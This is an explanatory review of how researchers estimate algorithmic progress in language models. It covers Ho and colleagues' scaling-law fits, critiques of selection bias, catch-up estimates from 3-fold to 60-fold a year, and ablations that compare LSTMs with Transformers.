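*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text. The team needed a measure of performance that researchers had reported for a decade, and chose the loss on three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text. The team gathered over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models itself. Only 231 had a known loss, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. Some papers reported many similar models, so the main analysis used at most three from each, which removed about 50 more.

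The team started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced parameters and data with effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year the model appeared, and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g_N and g_D measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. If g_D is 0.9, for example, a billion tokens are as useful as e^0.9 billion, or about 2.5 billion, would have been a year earlier. The team left out E, the loss that no model can avoid, because it could not estimate E well from these data and including it hardly changed the halving time.

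Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute from better methods is g_N + g_D. To find each rate, the team estimated how fast the corresponding term of the loss fell per year and divided by the exponent for parameters or data. The published estimates show how this works:

| | Yearly effect of newer methods | Exponent | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 |
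| Data | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 |
| Both together | | | 0.96 |

A growth rate of 0.96 means a 2.6-fold improvement each year and a halving time of ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The team's median, from resampled data, is 8.4 months. As a check, the team also calculated that better methods take 8.6 months to lower the loss as much as doubling compute does when a developer divides the compute well between parameters and data.

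The estimate of the total effect is more reliable than the estimates of its two parts. Neither yearly effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and resamples that give a higher estimate for one tend to give a lower estimate for the other. The table therefore isn't good evidence that nearly all the progress was in the use of data.

The team tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some allowed progress in only one of the two inputs, and others gave each collection of text its own exponents. To choose between them, the team used leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant fitting each equation to all the models except one, predicting the omitted model's loss, and repeating this for every model. This penalises equations flexible enough to fit noise in the data. The team preferred a version in which A and B differ between the three collections but the exponents and rates of progress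 do not. This version explained about 91 percent of the variation in the losses of the omitted models. One other version predicted very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each collection.

Versions of the equation with different kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time, did almost as well. The data are therefore also compatible with methods whose advantage grows with compute, a possibility the preferred equation rules out. That equation also assumes a constant rate of progress. When the team allowed the rate to change once, at the start of 2017, progress looked much faster afterwards, but when they placed the change at other points between 2016 and 2020, the rates before and after differed little.

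Newer models can also use longer passages of text to predict the next token, which lowers their measured loss and could affect the estimate. The team roughly calculates that longer passages reduced the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether to count this reduction as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since new methods made the longer passages practical. The estimate covers only pre-training and can't separate better algorithms from better data.

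### Why the published intervals differ

The March 2024 preprint estimates that required compute halved about every 8 months, with an interval of around 5 to 14 months. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also estimates about 8 months, but its interval is around 2 to 22 months. The preprint's headline interval covers the uncertainty in the preferred equation, assuming that the equation is right. The NeurIPS headline interval pools results from many versions of the equation, so it also covers the uncertainty about which version to use.

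| Source of estimate | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Improvement per year | Interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Preprint, ten best equations | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9-fold | 1.6–256 |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 3.9-fold | 2.1–12 |
| NeurIPS, pooled equations | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0-fold | 1.4–133 |

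The preprint already contained a pooled interval almost as wide as the later one, but didn't use it as the headline result. The confidence levels also differ. The preprint gives 95 percent intervals, while the NeurIPS version gives a 90 percent interval for the preferred equation and labels the pooled one 95 percent in one place and 90 percent in others.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a joint first author, later gave the result as 3-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64. He says this interval is wider than the original because the team calculated it with updated data. It is almost certainly the NeurIPS interval in different units rather than a third estimate, since 64-fold a year is a halving time of exactly 2 months and 1.5-fold a year is one of about 21 months. Ho also reports that an outside researcher, Parker Whitfill, found a bug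 in the original code that made little difference to the numbers.

The fast end of these intervals is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of it too. It arises because the growth rates are ratios, and dividing by the very small exponent that some resamples give produces a huge rate of progress. The team also applied the fixed-performance method to its own data. The preprint gives halving times of 6 to 15 months for three performance levels, while the NeurIPS version, which uses a partly different selection of models, gives 12 and 17 months for two. These estimates rest on few models, but they support the slower half of the range more than the faster half.

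There is also little direct evidence that the yearly gains compound over long periods. The team's central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, but its data include no observed gain as large as 10,000-fold. Early researchers rarely trained models with enough compute to allow such a comparison.

### When compute and methods go together

Training compute grew and algorithms improved over the same period, so the trend over time isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. To separate the two statistically, researchers have to rely heavily on comparing models from about the same time that used different amounts of compute. If the models that used more compute have lower loss, researchers attribute the difference to compute. They then count the remaining improvement between years as algorithmic progress.

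Ho and colleagues' equation gives every laboratory in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can go wrong if some laboratories have better methods than others. These differences would add only noise if they were unrelated to compute, but a laboratory decides how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

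Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.10 nats. In 2022, a small laboratory trains a model with 10²² FLOP and a large one uses 10²⁴. By 2024, both use ten times as much compute and have made their methods ten times as efficient. The loss at each laboratory has therefore fallen by 0.20 nats, half from more compute and half from better methods. Suppose also that an analyst tries to work out this split knowing only the compute, the dates and the losses.

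If the laboratories have equally good methods, the large one's loss is 0.20 nats lower than the small one's in both years. The large laboratory has 100 times the compute, which is two tenfold increases, so the analyst correctly concludes that each tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.10 nats. The analyst then attributes half of the fall in loss between 2022 and 2024 to compute, and correctly infers a tenfold gain in efficiency from the other half.

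If the large laboratory's methods are also ten times as efficient as the small one's, the gap between them grows to 0.30 nats, and each tenfold increase in compute seems to account for 0.15 nats. Better methods then seem to account for only 0.05 nats of the fall over time, a third of the apparent effect of a tenfold increase in compute, so the analyst infers an efficiency gain of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2-fold. If instead the small laboratory has the better methods, the gap shrinks to 0.10 nats, compute seems half as useful as it is, and the analyst infers a thousandfold gain.

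| Laboratory with better methods | Apparent value of ten times the compute (nats) | Fall in loss left for methods (nats) | Inferred gain over two years | Inferred gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| The large one | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| The small one | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

The analyst's equation fits all four models perfectly in each case, so a good fit is no protection against this error.

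Whitfill proves the general result for a simplified equation with only one input. Let r be the true rate of progress and g the growth rate of the input, both on a logarithmic scale. Let v be the variance of the input around its trend, and c its covariance with the hidden differences in methods. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate is:

−(r + g) × c / (v + c)

The estimate is too low if models with better methods tend to use more compute (c is positive), and too high if they tend to use less (c is negative). In the invented example, counting in factors of ten over two years, r, g and v are all 1, so the error is −2/3 when c is 0.5 and +2 when c is −0.5. Overestimates can be much larger than underestimates because a negative c brings the denominator closer to zero.

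Better methods could plausibly go with either larger or smaller training runs. A company that can assemble the largest training sets probably also has good engineers, who find better methods. But a company with better methods may be able to lead the market with a smaller training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one.

To see how large the error might be, Whitfill simulated losses using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

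Whitfill also has some evidence that the published rate is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the methods the same, so this bias can't affect their experiments, which give a data exponent of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' exponent is about 0.04. If 0.37 is right and the yearly effect of newer methods stays the same, the published growth rate of data efficiency is about nine times too high, and an apparent improvement of 2.5-fold a year would shrink to 1.1-fold.

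Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents don't measure quite the same thing. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent describes only the loss above E, while Ho and colleagues left E out, so theirs describes the whole loss. The re-estimated Chinchilla equation gives a loss of 2.55 nats for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and the best balance of model size and data. Only 0.36 nats of that comes from limited data, so using 1 percent more data would lower the whole loss by about 0.05 percent. The experimental figure to compare with 0.04 is therefore closer to 0.05 than to 0.37, which removes much of the ninefold gap.

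Ho and colleagues also noticed the low exponents, but preferred another explanation because adding E to their equation barely changed the exponents. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In much of that range, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which has low exponents, is about as steep as Hoffmann and colleagues', so it is hard to tell from the data which law is right. Selection bias may still be present, but the low exponents are weak evidence for it.

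Ho accepts the criticism in his article for Epoch AI. He calls the assumption that all laboratories have equally good software "clearly false" and says the objection may be devastating for his estimate. He still thinks that efficiency improves several times over each year, partly because estimates made in different ways all show rapid progress. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose to train.

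Ho's other argument compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, so better methods or data must explain its higher score. Ho calculates this as an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. But to express the improvement as a multiple of compute, he has to know how much the score would have risen from extra compute alone. He estimates this from other GPT models, and OpenAI also improved its methods as it scaled those up. By Whitfill's reasoning, this would lead him to overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate the rate of progress.

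Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers could run experiments in which they set both the compute and the methods, or look for events that changed a laboratory's compute without affecting its methods. Hernandez and Brown came fairly close to the experimental approach in 2020, because they trained most of their models themselves. But their result concerns image recognition at the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012.

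## Why do recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year?

The 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year was based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text. Newer estimates use benchmark scores, mostly of models released since 2023, and range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The gap is partly because the highest figures measure catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The rest comes largely from thin data, since a single model, or a small change in the assumed benefit of extra compute, can multiply the result several-fold.

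### Building one scale from 40 benchmarks

In their Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025, Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks through models that had scores on several. Suppose one model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are. Together with their other scores, that gap shows how much harder the hard test is than the easy one, although neither model has scores on both.

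Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of around 200 models this way, each with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 1.6, GPT-4.5 about 2.1 and GPT-5 about 2.6. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year since 2023, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When the team repeated the calculation 100 times with random benchmarks left out, 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall rate of improvement is therefore fairly well established, but how much of it came from better methods is much less certain.

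### Why one paper gives answers from 3 to 20

The team described each model with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The team estimated k from three families of Meta's models: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among the best models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the three families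 disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute helps less, more of the observed improvement must have come from better methods, and matching those methods with compute alone would take more compute. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the main result ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold.

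Two other ways of finding k give very different answers. One fits a line through all the models with known compute, regardless of date, and gives a k of 0.22 and progress of only 2.7-fold a year. The team expects this rate to be too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the line attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute.

An ordinary regression with the release date added to the equation gives 20-fold a year instead. It puts the yearly rise in b at 0.37, which implies a k of about 0.12. With the main estimate of k, the same rise would mean 9-fold a year, so most of the difference between 6 and 20 comes from the different estimates of k. The regression estimates k poorly because compute and release dates rise together.

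A fourth approach, which doesn't use k, gives an estimate of 10-fold a year. Within a band of capability 0.3 units wide, the team selected the first model and each later one that used less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models is the yearly fall in compute. Ten bands had enough models, and their rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. Many of these bands overlap and share models, so they provide less evidence than ten separate bands would. The team considers this approach less reliable than its main one.

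Comparing the training compute of two similarly capable models can also give an absurd estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved 5-fold every month, they would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The gap surely reflects a difference between the companies in how much compute they used to reach the same capability, rather than a month of progress.

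### How Scher gets 16 and 60

Aaron Scher used this direct approach as his main method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each multiple of 5 from 5 to 65, he found the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. These models form the compute frontier at that score, and a line through them gives the yearly rate.

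Twelve of the scores had enough models to fit a line, and their median rate is 16-fold a year. To get the higher figure, Scher averaged the logarithms of the rates, giving more weight to the scores he trusted more. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, which had at most two frontier models each. The result is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

Much of the difference between 16 and 60 times a year comes from a single score. At a score of 45, the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year, a rate Scher extrapolated from six models released within seven months. At the other eight weighted scores, it fell between 9-fold and 210-fold a year, and averaging those eight with the same weights gives about 25-fold. The first model on the frontier at 45 is xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, by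 Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that methods didn't improve that much in a week.

Critics suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models that used a lot of compute for their capability, were driving his results. When he removed both, the weighted figure fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The rate at 45 is still extreme without Grok 3.

The result also depends on which models are included. Scher left out models whose compute Epoch AI considers speculative. Including them raises the median to 70-fold a year, because Grok 4 then becomes the starting point for the four highest scores, where the rates exceed 100 million-fold a year. With only the most confident compute estimates, the median is 13-fold and the weighted figure is 47-fold. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted figure to between 21-fold and 25-fold in all three versions. A catch-up rate of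 13-fold to 25-fold a year is therefore easier to defend than 60-fold.

Errors in the data tend to push the rate up. The method selects the models with the lowest compute figures, so an underestimate can determine the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year, partly because of wrong compute figures for two small models, which Scher then corrected. Some models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. One is OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would never have been on the frontier.

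Scher also compared two models from one developer, Alibaba, whose compute he could calculate. Qwen3-30B-A3B used an eleventh of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and did better, which is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction in compute a year. Some of the newer model's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers, but the two models' base versions, which lack most of the post-training, scored similarly. The pair is good evidence that very fast catch-up happens, but it can't show how typical that is, because Scher chose models near the compute frontier.

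### Judgements and other estimates

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He warns that this figure might change from one day to the next. His review also lists an estimate of 3-fold a year, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived from a statistical model.

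Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth 1.2 or 2 times the compute, and occasionally 10 times. He can see results that outsiders can't, but he gave no calculation, and his figure includes better ways of running a model on the hardware.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that this leads to double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60 percent. Inside the company, this looks like a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But an outsider who compares the two training runs sees the same utilisation and more chips, and so counts the whole increase as growth in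 compute. The writer, who admits to having no experience of training language models, is guessing at what Amodei had in mind. Still, if his 4 includes such gains, multiplying it by the growth in compute counts them twice.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Method | Central value (times per year) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Mostly pre-training | k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
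| Ho and colleagues, pooled | Mostly pre-training | k from all models, ignoring dates | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Mostly pre-training | Capability regressed on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct | Mostly pre-training | Falling compute within capability bands | 10 | 2–400 (range of bands) |
| Scher, MIRI, median | Mostly pre-training | Compute frontier at 12 scores | 16 | 2–30,000 (range of scores) |
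| Scher, MIRI, weighted | Mostly pre-training | Compute frontier at 9 scores | 57 | 9–30,000 (range of scores) |
| Scher, MIRI, overall view | Pre- and post-training | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Mostly pre-training | Comparison of two models | None given | 2–5 |
| Ho, Epoch AI | Pre- and post-training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
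| Amodei | Not specified | Guess | 4 | None given |

Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives one of the lower rates, 2 to 5 times a year. But the comparison covers five years, over which that rate compounds to a total gain of 32 to about 3,100 times. Most of the higher rates cover two years or less.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher distinguishes catch-up from algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods at a given amount of compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute an older method would have needed to reach a new capability, and usually nobody has tried to reach it with the older method. Measuring catch-up requires only a list of models with their dates, scores and compute.

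Catch-up could well be faster than frontier progress. Once one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting and may learn how it was done. They may also be improving on an inefficient first attempt, such as Grok 3. But frontier progress could be faster if older methods run into steeply diminishing returns, because reaching a new capability with them might then take an enormous amount of compute. Forecasters need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a smaller developer can match today's best model, but they can't assume that the best models would improve at the same rate on a fixed amount of compute.

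Fast rates over a few months also don't necessarily last for years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites nanochat, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Cheaper hardware explains about 6-fold of that, which leaves 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At 16-fold a year, the saving over seven years would have been about 270 million-fold. Nanochat is one project and may not be the cheapest way to match GPT-2, so the true rate at that level could be higher, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 16-fold a year.

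### Teachers, tests and missing compute

Distillation makes catching up seem to take little compute because the smaller model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Scher deliberately includes distilled models. Later developers usually have stronger models to learn from, so they do save this compute. The saving is much less relevant to progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

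Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main result, but including them lowered it only from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. This suggests that distillation isn't the main reason for their high rate. The test is weak, though, because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it appeared, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

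Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, which makes newer models seem more efficient than they are in general use. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results major developers publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance. At the team's average k, doubling training compute would raise scores by about the same amount. Tuning could therefore add noticeably to a rate measured over a single year, but it can't explain a rate of 10-fold or more unless its effect is much larger than this test found.

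The index Scher used has a related bias. It includes tasks in which a model has to act on its own with software tools, and developers hardly trained for those in 2023. Older models therefore score lower than they might have with a little suitable training. Scher thinks this is acceptable for anyone who cares about the tasks people want done now.

Most of the compute figures cover only pre-training. This hardly matters for older models, which used very little compute for post-training. But if a recent model used equal amounts for both, its true training compute is twice the recorded figure. This error has a larger effect on the yearly rate when the models compared were released close together. For two models released seven months apart, it would inflate the rate 3.3-fold. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his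 models, with Grok 4 an exception. He also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to inference compute.

### What better post-training adds

Post-training and related techniques can bring large gains, but the evidence covers individual improvements rather than yearly rates. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results and found that most techniques improved performance on the tasks they helped with as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Showing a model a few solved examples in its prompt was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on one set of language tests. Asking it to work step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model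 choose the best was equivalent to more than 26 times, although producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

The survey relied on other researchers' experiments and reports no single figure with high confidence. It also did not establish how much the techniques would achieve in combination, so multiplying their gains together would be a mistake. Each gain happens only once, so a technique equivalent to 10 times the compute that spreads through the field over two years contributes a factor of 3.2 a year during that time and nothing afterwards.

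Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure for post-training, an informal 3-fold estimate that Anthropic published without any reasoning. If it were right, and were multiplied by a 3-fold yearly gain from pre-training, the total would be 9-fold a year. That is close to Ho's judgement, but both figures are too uncertain for their agreement to mean much.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the institute's work up to September 2026, and none of the summaries published after Ho's review gives a new yearly rate. Researchers can now test a prediction by Scher, though. A Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index he used in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and gave an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic who had called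 his method unreliable forecast a 13-fold fall. Researchers will need scores on the 2025 version of the index to check the result, because Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks over time.

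## What does measured algorithmic progress consist of?

The estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year don't show which improvements produced the gains. Researchers have since tried to find out by retraining small models with old and new parts. At that scale, the gains from known inventions add up to far less than the estimates imply. The rest may have come from a few inventions that help more as compute grows, or from better training data.

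### Replacing one part at a time

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) started with a scaled-down version of GPT-2 and added one improvement at a time. They trained each version for 50,000 steps at two model sizes. They measured an improvement's gain as the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the improved model needed.

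| Improvement | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode the order of the tokens. Other techniques change attention, the operation in which a Transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query and sparse attention need less computation or memory, while FlashAttention runs faster on the same chips but hardly changes the number of arithmetic operations.

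Sanderson and colleagues expected the more efficient forms of attention to help only in large models. At the larger of the two sizes tested, these forms stopped being harmful, but neither clearly beat the plain model, and the two sizes are close together. The improvements that were expected to help at every scale lost much of their advantage in the larger model. Some of the published numbers also conflict. At the larger size, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than layer normalisation, yet its listed gain is below 1.

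The team took its largest estimated gains from other researchers' results. It credits the Transformer with a 20- to 50-fold gain, based on the compute that translation models used in 2017. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) suggests that such compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The team's own experiments are too small to support that figure.

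In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older or alternative one and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Newer part | Part it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
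| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. When the team reversed four of the changes together, multiplying their separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. (Reading the result off individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7×.) For the modern Transformer compared with an LSTM, the leading design before it, multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the team measured 7.9×.

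Gundlach and colleagues suggest that model components work best with others from the same period. An old component may therefore hurt performance more in an otherwise new model than it did in older models, which would exaggerate the value of its replacement. For instance, the Adam optimiser helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used a different optimiser.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 76-fold at this small scale. They multiply the 7.9-fold gain from their experiments by published estimates for improvements they didn't test: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenisers, which split text into tokens. The total is far below the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' central rate.

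### How the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

The total could be much higher for large models if some of the gains grow with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly and process a whole passage in parallel during training.

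The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and the largest Transformer 29 million. The team took 1.9 nats as the loss that no model can avoid and fitted the remaining loss as a power of training compute:

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older parts | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The newer parts hardly change the exponent, so their gain stays roughly constant as compute grows. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer changes the exponent considerably. To reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 nats it needed 29 times as much.

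Given these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match the loss of a Transformer with older parts that uses compute C. The Transformer's gain is the ratio of these two amounts, so it is scale-dependent, growing as C^0.33 and roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

### The gain from correcting the scaling rule

The gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation is correct and used it to predict the loss of a model trained with compute split between parameters and data by the older rule. They then calculated the minimum compute needed to reach that loss with the best split.

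At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for example, the older rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter. The team calculated that a well-balanced model would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute.

However, the team used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally printed, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be wrong. The re-estimated constants give a smaller gain at large scale:

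| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with the printed constants | Gain with the re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

Both columns show why the mistake was easy to miss. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, and following the wrong one is seriously inefficient only for much larger runs. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

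### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM by 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models that year. The shares are calculated from logarithms.

| Source | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the older scaling rule | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the scaling rule | 3.7 | 16% |
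| Mixture-of-experts and newer parts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. Using the re-estimated constants would raise the Transformer's share from 352-fold to about 550-fold. The total would stay the same, because the team measured Transformers with a good balance of parameters and data and then subtracted the benefit of the better scaling rule.

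The 3,360-fold total from 2012 to 2023 corresponds to 2.1-fold a year. The first preprint gave 6,930-fold, as does the abstract Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026. The current version gives about half that figure, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation.

The largest LSTM runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the final estimate, so a small error in an exponent greatly changes the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When they kept the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range overstates the uncertainty because it includes curves that don't fit the observed losses. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent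 changes still made up most of the gain.

The exponents could also be wrong for reasons that this test doesn't cover. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team had a similar problem with the SGD optimiser, which seemed unworkable for Transformers until other researchers found suitable settings. Hoffmann and colleagues' larger Transformers also improved faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.154, a difference the team attributes at least partly to the data and tokeniser. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the case for scale dependence persuasive but objects to extrapolating so far, because the pattern might change with scale.

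Gundlach and colleagues calculate a remaining gap of 6.5-fold between the 3,360-fold gain and Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. The gap is this small partly because the figures cover different periods. Ho and colleagues describe theirs as nine years of progress, while the 3,360 covers eleven. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of about 2.8-fold a year, eleven years would give a gain of roughly 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold.

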